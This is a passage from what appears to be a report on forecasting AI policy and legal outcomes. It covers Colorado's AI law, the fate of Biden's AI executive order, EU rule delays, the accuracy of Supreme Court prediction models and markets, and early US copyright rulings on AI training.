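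The replacement also requires much less. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, and relies on transparency instead. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems and doesn't let individuals sue.

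A forecaster who relied on the text of Colorado's 2024 AI statute would have been right that the state would regulate AI in high-stakes decisions, but wrong about the start date and the main duty. Experienced observers made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when CAID advised companies to treat Colorado's existing laws as a floor in a report that also described the working group's plan to repeal the most important of them. The plan passed within weeks. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that lawmakers had been trying to revise the Act ever since Polis signed it, and those attempts were a better clue to its future than its text.

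### The order that lasted fifteen months

The safety-test reporting duty in President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 started on time but did not last. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers to report on their safety tests, and the department began doing so in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but the rule was still a draft when Biden left office.

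On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order (Federal Register, 2025). Because the AI order had drawn partly on emergency powers, Trump also had to report its revocation to Congress, which he did in March (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

Some of what agencies had done under the order outlasted its revocation. Trump told his advisers to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up within days of the order, survived the review under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

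A forecaster looking at earlier executive orders would have had little warning of a revocation. Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and later presidents have revoked about a quarter of them. The average chance that a new president would revoke an order during the next term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the new president came from the other party, or at most about 16%.

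Those figures include many obscure orders, but Biden's AI order was prominent. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it, and the Republican platform repeated the promise in July 2024. The base rate was a reasonable starting point in October 2023, but from July 2024 the best forecast of the order's survival was the chance that Trump would lose the election.

What an order does also affects how long it lasts. Presidents have revoked 21% of the orders that sold, moved or set aside government property or staff, and 30% of the rest. Land is hard to get back once sold, whereas a new president can end a reporting requirement with a signature.

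### How often the first date holds

The AI Act's delay had a close precedent in the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which legislators passed in 2017 to apply from 26 May 2020. When the pandemic struck, they postponed that date by a year, adopting the change three weeks after it was proposed. Devices certified under the older rules had until May 2024 at the latest to comply. But too few organisations were qualified to issue new certificates, so in March 2023 legislators approved a second delay, about ten weeks after it was proposed. It extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for others. The AI Act's delay had similar causes, since in both cases companies had a legal duty before the system for showing compliance was ready.

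The EU's proposed ePrivacy Regulation, on the confidentiality of electronic communications, never became law. The Commission wanted it to apply from 25 May 2018, but Parliament and the Council had still not agreed on a text when the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

The GDPR began to apply on schedule in May 2018, even though the European Commission had reported in January that only two member states had passed the national laws needed to go with it. But the GDPR replaced a 1995 law, so data protection authorities already existed, and companies could comply without waiting for technical standards.

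| Rule | First date for its main duties | What happened | Kept first date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | Applied on the day and still does | Yes |
| Biden's AI order | January 2024 | Reporting began, then Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Yes |
| Medical Device Regulation | 26 May 2020 | Applied a year late, with longer extensions for older devices | No |
| ePrivacy Regulation | 25 May 2018 | Never adopted | No |
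| Colorado's AI Act | 1 February 2026 | Postponed, then repealed before it began | No |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 | No |

Of the six proposals, five became law and two took effect on the date first set. Only the GDPR both started on time and is still in force. If the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share that start on time would be wide, from about 4% to 78%.

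These cases also overrepresent delayed laws, because people write about delays, while rules that start on time seldom make news. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, and California's SB 53, all took effect on the dates in their final texts. Adding these four brings the number of AI rules that took effect on schedule to six out of ten.

The length of the wait may explain some of the difference. Those four rules and Biden's order gave companies about three months or less between publication and the first duty, and all five began on time. The GDPR, the Medical Device Regulation, the AI Act's stand-alone high-risk rules and Colorado's AI Act gave at least 20 months, and only the GDPR kept its date. A long wait gives companies time to lobby and legislators at least one more session to change their minds. Legislators also choose long waits for duties that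 are difficult to meet, so the difficulty may matter more than the wait. With nine cases, anyone who looks for a dividing line after seeing the results will probably find one, so this pattern needs testing on laws chosen without regard to their history.

### How long adopted policies last

Repealing an American statute takes another statute, and most bills fail. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals of federal statutes between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Between 2013 and 2016 Congress held more than fifty votes to repeal the Affordable Care Act, which is still in force. Estimating a major law's chance of repeal in a given year would also require the number of major laws in force that year.

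The economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) measured persistence more directly in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* He traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He used a regression discontinuity design. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is much like one that wins 49.5%, so if the measures that barely passed fare differently afterwards from those that barely failed, passing is the most likely cause.

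A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. The gap was already about that size after 20 years and shrank little afterwards. An 80% survival rate over 100 years means losing only about 0.2% of policies a year. It matters just as much to a forecaster that nearly two in five narrow defeats were eventually reversed, much as California followed its vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53.

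Freitas-Groff's data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention once the vote is over. He did not find that voters came to like the policies they had passed. Persistence was weaker for policies likely to attract more interest after the vote, and it did not depend on how important a policy seemed, how much it cost or which side had backed it.

That exception is a reason for caution about AI. Colorado's legislators kept arguing about their AI law, and the European debate resumed within about a year of the Act taking effect. While companies are still preparing to comply with a law for the first time, it has not reached the quiet period that protects most policies. The difference between a referendum and a statute is probably a smaller problem, because Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in smaller samples of state and congressional legislation.

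Freitas-Groff's findings on referendums apply less well to executive orders. When asked whether his results extended to federal regulation, he said research on executive orders had found even lower rates of repeal but could not show what would have happened without a given order, since another president might have issued the same one. His study avoids that problem by comparing referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, which is not possible for executive orders. The AI order also faced the two conditions that make reversal most likely, a successor from the other party and a subject that stayed in the news.

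Detailed technical duties are even harder to forecast, because Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if it, or some version of it, was in place. By that standard, the AI Act has survived intact. Colorado's policy of regulating AI in high-stakes decisions arguably has too, although its duty to prevent discrimination is gone and no company has yet had to comply with any of it. He also found that when Congress rejected a proposal, a weaker form often passed later, and that policies with more room for negotiation persisted less. Start dates, reporting thresholds and lists of exempt industries are among the most negotiable parts of a law. His figures support high odds that Colorado will have some law on automated decisions in 2036, but they are almost no help in predicting whether that law will still give people a right to human review.

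## How well can court decisions be predicted?

Companies and campaigners can challenge a law in court, and judges can suspend it, narrow it or strike it down. Most research on forecasting such rulings concerns the US Supreme Court, which publishes each justice's vote and whose past decisions scholars have coded in a detailed public database. The best forecasters predict the winner far more often than a coin toss would, but only slightly more often than a rule that ignores the facts of the case.

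### The petitioner usually wins

A party that loses in a lower court can petition the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The justices choose which petitions to hear, and they seldom take a case if they think the lower court was right, so the petitioner usually wins. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) puts the petitioner's historical success rate at 66% or more. Always predicting a win for the petitioner is therefore right about two times in three, which is the baseline for forecasts of the Court.

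The reversal rate varies with the lower court. According to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)*, the justices have overturned 79% of the rulings they took from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The rate also varies over time. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, found reversals in 63% of cases over the most recent 35 terms, but in only about 40% of all cases since 1816. For much of its history the Court had to hear most of the appeals that reached it, and it gained wide control over which cases it heard only in 1925. A forecaster who relied on the rate since 1816 would still predict "affirm" today, and would have done badly for the past 50 years.

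### A model against 83 experts

The best-known contest between statistics and legal expertise covered the Supreme Court's 2002 term. Two political scientists and two law professors ran it, and *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) reports the result. The researchers described the design on a Washington University in St. Louis web page in October 2002, as the term began, and posted their forecasts before the justices heard oral argument.

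The statistical model learned from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used classification trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions to reach a prediction. Two trees predicted whether the Court would rule unanimously in a liberal or a conservative direction. If they gave no clear answer, nine more trees each predicted one justice's vote. The trees used only six facts: which appeals court the case came from, its subject, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner claimed that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

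The human forecasters were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of the 83 had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. Up to three specialists in the relevant field predicted each case, and they could use any information they liked.

The model named the winner in 51 of 68 cases, or 75%. The experts were right in 101 of 171 individual predictions, or 59%. When a majority of the experts on a case agreed, that majority was right 66% of the time. On individual justices' votes, the model was right 67% of the time and the experts 68%. The experts were worst at predicting Sandra Day O'Connor's votes, which often decided the case, so they could call most of the votes in a case correctly and still name the wrong winner.

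Martin and colleagues did not report how often the Court reversed in those 68 cases. If it reversed at the usual two-in-three rate, a forecaster who always said "reverse" would have been right about 45 times, far more often than the experts and six times fewer than the model. A forecaster with a true success rate of two in three would match or beat the model's 51 correct forecasts about 9% of the time by luck. A programming error also weakens the test. The forecasts first posted were not the ones the trees produced, and the published results use the corrected ones.

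The model could not distinguish between two cases from that term that challenged race-conscious admissions at the University of Michigan, one at the undergraduate college and the other at the law school. The cases matched on all six facts the model used, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. It was right about the undergraduate case and wrong about the law school case. Experts also did better on technical questions of procedure. In a dispute over whether an employer could move a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

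### Two centuries of cases

One term is a small sample, so Katz and colleagues tested a method on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and updated it at the start of each term using only earlier terms. The model correctly predicted the winner in 70.2% of cases. The strongest baseline, which predicted whichever outcome had been more common over the previous ten terms, was right in 67.5%.

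The model's 2.7-point margin over the baseline is too consistent over so many cases to be luck. It also slightly understates the model's advantage, because Katz and colleagues helped the baseline by choosing its ten-term window with hindsight. But the model did worse relative to the simple rules after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) re-ran the model's method on the 56 cases of the term that began in October 2024. Using only the information available by oral argument, the method was right 73% of the time, exactly as often as predicting reversal in every case.

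### Strasbourg and the test on later cases

Katz and colleagues avoided the common shortcut of randomly splitting the cases into training and test sets. Cases from the same period share features such as the political mood and relations among the judges, so a model trained on some of a year's rulings picks up information about the others that no real forecaster would have had.

In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a program could tell from the text of a case, with 79% accuracy, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The program looked for words and short phrases associated with each outcome. The researchers used 584 judgments on three rights and split them for training and testing without regard to date. Half of the judgments had found a violation.

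Masha Medvedeva and colleagues later extended the approach to nine rights and averaged 75% accuracy with shuffled cases. When they trained on older judgments and tested on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. The subjects of complaints, the countries involved and the court's wording all change over time, so phrases associated with violations in one decade predict them less well in the next. The researchers also reached 65% accuracy using only the judges' surnames.

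Even the lower figures overstate how well the method forecasts rulings. The programs read the court's published judgments, and the people who wrote the summaries of facts probably knew how the cases had ended. A lawyer trying to predict a ruling would have only the parties' submissions. The cases were also split equally between violations and non-violations, which makes the baseline 50%, but the court has found at least one violation in more than four out of five judgments.

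### What the argument adds

Stiglitz reports the highest accuracy so far from a test on later cases. He took Llama 3.1, a language model Meta released before the October 2024 term began, and trained it further on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received information from the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the oral argument transcript, but no press coverage or commentary. It then predicted the outcomes of cases in the 2024 term.

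It correctly predicted the winner in 82% of cases and 74% of individual votes. The leading crowd forecast, from an online league called FantasySCOTUS, correctly predicted 76% of winners and about 80% of votes. The crowd could read commentary and wait until just before a ruling, which may explain its lead on votes.

| Forecaster | Cases | Winner named correctly | Simple rule on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
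| Model, 2002 term (Martin and colleagues) | 68 | 75% | Not reported |
| Experts, 2002 term (Martin and colleagues) | 68 | 59% | Not reported |
| Model, 1816–2015 (Katz and colleagues) | About 28,000 | 70.2% | 67.5% |
| Model with oral argument, 2024 term (Stiglitz) | 56 | 82% | 73% |
| Model without oral argument, 2024 term (Stiglitz) | 56 | 71% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd, 2024 term (Stiglitz) | 56 | 76% | 73% |

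The model predicted 46 cases correctly, the crowd about 43 and the simple rule 41. The 95% confidence interval around the model's 82% accuracy runs from about 70% to 90%, which includes the accuracy of both the crowd and the simple rule. The results could also have leaked into the model's predictions, because Stiglitz used leading language models to extract information from the case documents, and any language model trained after the rulings could have had the results in its training data.

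The model's Brier score for individual votes was 0.17, against about 0.23 for a forecaster who gave every reversal a 65% chance, the actual share that term. Stiglitz compares it with the 0.35 scored by someone who gives every reversal a 100% chance. For case outcomes the model scored 0.16, against 0.20 for a constant forecast set at the actual share of reversals. Its Brier skill score for case outcomes was therefore a little under 0.2, about what Nay's model achieved for newly introduced bills in Congress.

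Most of the model's errors came from predicting too many reversals. It identified only seven of the 15 cases that the Court affirmed, and only one of the six that it affirmed unanimously. One of the misses was *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the justices upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. But every prediction the model made with at least 75% confidence was correct. It also did unusually well on cases decided in June, which tend to be the most controversial, because the justices often split on them along familiar ideological lines.

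The version without oral argument was right in 71% of cases, slightly less often than the simple rule. In an article written soon after he joined the Court, Roberts found that the side facing more questions lost 86% of the 28 cases he examined. Questions can reveal a justice's doubts, but they come only a few months before the ruling, and years after the legislature passed the law in dispute. The 2002 model did well without them, though luck could have helped in a sample of only 68 cases.

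The same caution applies to individual forecasters with impressive records. Josh Blackman, one of Katz's co-authors, founded FantasySCOTUS in 2009. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) reports that its best players got up to 85% of cases right. If 1,000 players each had a 70% chance of calling any case correctly, and each predicted 60 cases independently, about six of them would reach 85% by luck. Repeating that score in later terms would be much better evidence of skill.

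### Language models in the 2025 term

General-purpose language models can attempt the same task without special training. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked four of them (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) to predict the outcome of every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four came out before the term started, so they could not have learned the outcomes in training.

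The models predicted some aspects of the rulings surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes came from classifying justices as conservative or liberal, which takes no analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

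Vote counts can hide this kind of mistake. Suppose a model predicts that six conservative justices will outvote three liberals to reverse a ruling, and all nine vote to reverse. The model has predicted the outcome and six of the nine votes correctly, although it misread what the case was about. Unanimous decisions are common, and made up more than two in five in the 2024 term. Stronger models have since replaced these four, but a better model's score would show legal insight only if it beat a forecast based on ideology and the petitioner's advantage.

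A test on a single case shows much less. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) described a test that gave three legal AI products the materials from *Chatrie v. United States* and asked each to simulate the ruling. The case concerned whether police may use location records from every phone near a crime scene. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search, as the petitioner argued. A product could therefore have predicted the outcome correctly just by siding with the petitioner.

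### Ten million dollars on a tariff case

Prediction markets now offer contracts on major cases. The largest so far were on *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which was about whether a 1977 law on economic emergencies allowed President Trump to impose tariffs. Polymarket and Kalshi opened markets on the case on 2 September 2025, and traders bet more than $10 million in total.

Until the end of October, Polymarket's price implied a chance of between about 40% and 50% that the government would win, and Kalshi's price was sometimes in the 30s. Neither moved much when the two sides filed their main briefs. Just before oral argument on 5 November, the price was about 40%. It fell to 18% while the government's lawyer was still speaking, then settled at about 25%. It rose to the mid-30s early in 2026 and then fell back. In February 2026 the Court held that the law did not authorise the tariffs.

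The petitioner baseline was little help here, because the Court had joined two cases, and the government had petitioned in one and the companies in the other. The market gave forecasters a probability that this rule could not, and its price fell at the stage where Stiglitz's model also gained most. But the fall does not show whether the government's lawyer argued badly or the justices had already decided. Reporters at the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* also sensed scepticism on the bench, so the market's direction was not a special insight.

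The outcome is weak evidence about whether 25% was the right price. The government would probably have lost whether its true chance of winning was 25% or 40%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should have put the probability of the lower one at only about 56% after the ruling. Distinguishing a true chance of 25% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence would take about 60 separate cases, all priced at 25%. That is more cases than the Court usually decides after argument in a term.

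Prediction-market contracts on court cases must also resolve to yes or no, but a ruling doesn't always settle the question. The justices can dismiss a case, send it back on a procedural point, or agree on a result without a majority for any one reason. The tariff ruling concerned only one statute, and traders then turned to new contracts on whether Trump would impose tariffs by other means.

### Beyond the name of the winner

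For someone forecasting regulation, the reasons for a ruling often matter more than who won, because lower courts apply those reasons to later cases. Yet almost every test of Supreme Court prediction reduces the ruling to "affirm" or "reverse". Martin and colleagues thought a model could in principle predict which legal principle the Court would adopt, but only if researchers found a reliable way to code the arguments in past cases. Feldman gives the recent example of *Louisiana v. Callais*, in which observers at oral argument correctly expected the conservative majority to weaken the Voting Rights Act but found the scope of the ruling much harder to foresee.

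Lower courts are harder to forecast on a new question, and the Supreme Court's baseline does not apply to them. Federal appeals courts have to hear most of the appeals they receive, and they reverse fewer than one ruling in ten. Predicting that they will affirm is therefore usually correct for a routine appeal, but first rulings on a new kind of law, including those on AI, are seldom routine.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 federal appeals decisions on which the judges had disagreed. They changed the names, presented each side's best arguments with equal strength, and asked three 2024 language models which side should win. GPT-4o agreed with the court 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%. When asked each question 20 times in identical words, the models gave conflicting answers on between 11% and 50% of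 the questions. These models are now old, and they were judging who should win rather than predicting who would. Scores near 100% were not to be expected, since the judges had disagreed too. Still, the results suggest that the arguments alone reveal little about the outcome when both sides have a good case.

The hardest thing to predict is which disputes will reach the Supreme Court. Thousands of parties petition it each year, but in recent terms it has decided only 50 to 60 cases after argument. Parties also tend to settle when the likely result is clear, so the remaining disputes are disproportionately uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Court will hear a challenge to a given law within five years, and a two-in-three chance that the challenger will win if it does. The chance of the Court striking down the law in that time is then about 7%. Knowing how the justices would rule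 if they heard the case would change that figure only to 10% or zero, but learning that they had agreed to hear it would raise the figure to 67%.

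## Did earlier technology cases foretell how courts would treat AI?

The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that the lower courts had not settled the question either. The petitioner baseline doesn't help forecast these early rulings, so lawyers forecast them by analogy with older technologies. Copyright is the best test of that method because American courts have been ruling on new ways of copying for more than a century.

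Most of the AI cases depend on fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Under the first factor they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose.

### Six precedents

In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music, because people could not read it as music. Roll makers therefore owed composers nothing. Congress changed that in the Copyright Act of 1909, which entitled composers to two cents a roll.

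In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Court held by 5 to 4 that taping television programmes to watch later was fair use. Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, because they had substantial lawful uses.

The Ninth Circuit held in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) that people swapping whole songs online were not making fair use, and that Napster was probably liable for helping them. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a unanimous Supreme Court held that a company that distributes software to promote infringement is liable for its users' infringement, even if the software also has lawful uses.

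In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York held that Google made fair use of millions of library books when it scanned them for Google Books, a search tool that showed short extracts and did not replace the books.

*Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Warhol Foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Supreme Court found that this use served much the same purpose as the photograph, which weighed against fair use even though Warhol had added something new.

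The copying side won three of the six cases and lost three, so counting winners gives no useful forecast. The reasoning in each case has more specific implications for training AI.

| Precedent | Implied forecast for AI training |
|---|---|
| White-Smith | Developers win under the old statute, then Congress makes them pay |
| Sony | Developers win, because general-purpose models have many lawful uses |
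| Napster, Grokster | Developers lose if they rely on pirated copies |
| Google Books | Developers win if their models don't replace the works |
| Warhol | Developers lose if their products serve the same purpose as the works |

Some of these analogies are loose. Sony, Napster and Grokster were mainly about a company's responsibility for what its customers copied, whereas AI developers make the copies themselves. The last three rows also depend on whether a chatbot replaces a novel, which the two sides dispute.

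Both sides therefore cite the same cases. In a brief against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that Warhol undermined the decisions OpenAI relies on and that Google Books was a different kind of case. CCIA, a technology industry group, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training is fair use. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, the record industry reminded a judge that "pirate" services had also claimed to be defending innovation, and had lost.

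### What people predicted

Legal scholars made predictions well before the rulings, though without probabilities. In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), James Grimmelmann concluded that copyright law had, almost by accident, come to exempt copies that only computers read. In *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017), Benjamin Sobel thought the fair use defence might fail for machine learning that absorbs authors' expression and then competes with them. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued in *Fair Learning* (2021) that training should generally be lawful, which was more advice to judges than a forecast. Matthew Sag's *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023) predicted that training would be fair use in general, with exceptions where a model reproduces the works it was trained on.

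Practising lawyers began predicting in earnest after the first ruling, in February 2025, against a small company called Ross Intelligence. Debevoise's *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases* (2025) called the decision an early sign of how later courts might rule. Ropes & Gray's *Does Training an AI Model Using Copyrighted Works Infringe the Owners' Copyright* (2025) said it cast doubt on whether fair use would protect AI companies. But Olson (2025), in *Lawyers*, reported that others expected it to be an outlier, because judges could distinguish generative AI in many ways.

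### What the judges decided

Ross had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, taking many of the questions from headnotes, the summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's Westlaw database. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely declined in 2023 to decide the case without a trial, because the parties disputed the facts. In February 2025 he revisited that decision and ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use, so his earlier opinion was not a reliable indication of the outcome.

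On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling. It was the first time a US appeals court had ruled on AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

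Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes how the court treated the precedents. Ross argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it used only in training. The judges replied that Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Google's book search could send readers to the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. Ross also relied on software cases such as *Google v. Oracle* (2021), where courts had allowed copying needed to make programs work together. But Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, and used the headnotes because that was easier.

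Grimmelmann thought the law had exempted copying that only a computer reads, but Ross lost anyway. Sobel's distinction was also a poor guide here, because it implied that Ross's program, which wrote nothing of its own, should have been legally safer than a chatbot.

The first rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, from two federal judges in San Francisco, and both favoured the developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's Claude models on books was fair use. As Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, he also approved Anthropic's digital copies of books it had bought, but not the pirated books it kept in a permanent library. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found training highly transformative, so the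 authors needed strong evidence of harm to their market, and they had none.

Chhabria added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of those works copied theirs. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create too many competing writers. None of the six precedents settles the question, because no earlier machine could produce books in such quantities.

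### Scoring the winner and the reason

| Case | Who won on training | Main reason | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Copyright owner | Ross built a rival product with the same purpose | Warhol |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Developer | Training was highly transformative | Google Books |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Developer | The authors offered no evidence of market harm | None |

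A forecaster who predicted from Google Books that developers would win would have been right about the winner in two of the three cases, but right about the reason only in Bartz. In Kadrey, the result depended on what the authors' lawyers had put in the record. *AI Copyright*, a law professor's summary, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" (Contreras, 2026). A forecaster can't predict that from precedent, and another group of authors with better evidence could win before the same judge.

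Someone could have predicted all three winners by asking only whether each product replaced the copied work. But Ross advertised itself as a Westlaw substitute, which made the question easy in its case. The question is much harder to answer for song lyrics or news, and the two San Francisco judges disagreed about what counts as competition.

Forecasts based on the piracy cases would have been right about half the time. Anthropic lost on its pirated library, as Napster would suggest. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites, but Judge Chhabria found its training to be fair use and left a separate claim about distributing the files for later.

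At first, the lawyers who expected Ross to be an outlier predicted best, because the next two rulings went the other way on training. The Third Circuit's decision to affirm Ross complicates that. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, expects the court's reasoning to reach beyond this case. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong about merger, the rule that copyright does not protect words when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The court stressed that Ross's program was not generative AI.

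White-Smith, which held in 1908 that piano rolls were not copies because people couldn't read them, has been the worst guide. American law has defined copies more broadly since 1976, so a developer can't escape liability simply because people can't read a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In Europe, two courts gave opposite answers within a week on what counts as a copy. In November 2025, a British judge held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it had learned from, because it did not store them. A Munich court then held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics they had memorised. By late 2026, Congress had not set a fee for training, as it did for piano rolls in 1909.

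Precedent was a better guide to judges' questions than to their answers. Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training* noted that the Ross panel asked the traditional questions about what the company had copied, why, and whether the result competed with the original. The hearing also gave clues to the outcome, and two articles read them correctly. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reported that the judges seemed sceptical of Ross, and Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, thought they might rule on fair use rather than on a narrower ground.

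Trial judges have been harder to predict. A month before his ruling, Alsup said he was leaning towards finding that Anthropic had broken copyright law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025). Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing music publishers' claims that Anthropic copied their lyrics, appeared open to its fair use defence on 21 October 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called its arguments "slippery", Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

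Timing has been hard to forecast too. *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026), a February 2026 post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks these lawsuits, gave 15 July as the expected date of Lee's hearing, which took place three months later. The post also warned that most, if not all, of the cases it listed had already been extended at least once. That month, Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) correctly predicted that the year was unlikely to bring final answers on training, though this was a safe forecast.

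### Three cases out of 138

There are many copyright suits against AI companies but few rulings on whether training is fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's continually updated *Master List of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) counted 47 American suits in August 2025. A year later, the same blog's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) showed 138. Contreras lists only three suits with rulings on fair use in training, and developers won two of them. If those three were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate for developers anywhere from 9% to 99%.

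The AI fair-use rulings are not fully independent of one another. Alsup and Chhabria sit on the same court and ruled in the same week, and Chhabria responded to Alsup's opinion. Ross involved a different technology. That arguably leaves less than two full cases' worth of evidence on how courts treat chatbots. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that each San Francisco ruling was tied to the facts of its case.

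Cases that settle drop out of the record, and they are not a random sample. After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company infringes wilfully, and the claims covered nearly half a million books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The Ninth Circuit therefore never reviewed Alsup's view of training. Bartz counts as a win for the developer if forecasts are scored on the training ruling, but as a loss if they are scored on whether authors would be paid.

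By August 2026, one of the three music companies suing the song generator Suno had also settled, as had two of the three suing its rival Udio. Developers with the most damaging facts against them have the strongest reason to settle, so the cases that reach judgment may make developers' legal position look better than it is.

Settlements also influenced which precedents exist. In 2008 Google agreed to settle the book-scanning dispute for $125 million. If a judge had not rejected that settlement in 2011, the case would not have produced the ruling that lawyers for AI companies rely on most.

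### Free speech

The Supreme Court was slow to protect the first new medium it considered. In 1915 it treated films as a business, not as speech, and let Ohio censor them. It did not change its mind until 1952. It acted much faster on the internet, striking down limits on indecent material in 1997, a year after Congress passed them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it overturned California's ban on selling violent video games to children.

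The Supreme Court's record on social media is more mixed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority said that a platform's choices about which posts to show are expression, but the Court sent the challenges to Texas's and Florida's laws back to lower courts without deciding them. Trial judges suspended several state laws restricting children's accounts. In 2025, though, the Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the lawsuit continued, and upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites.

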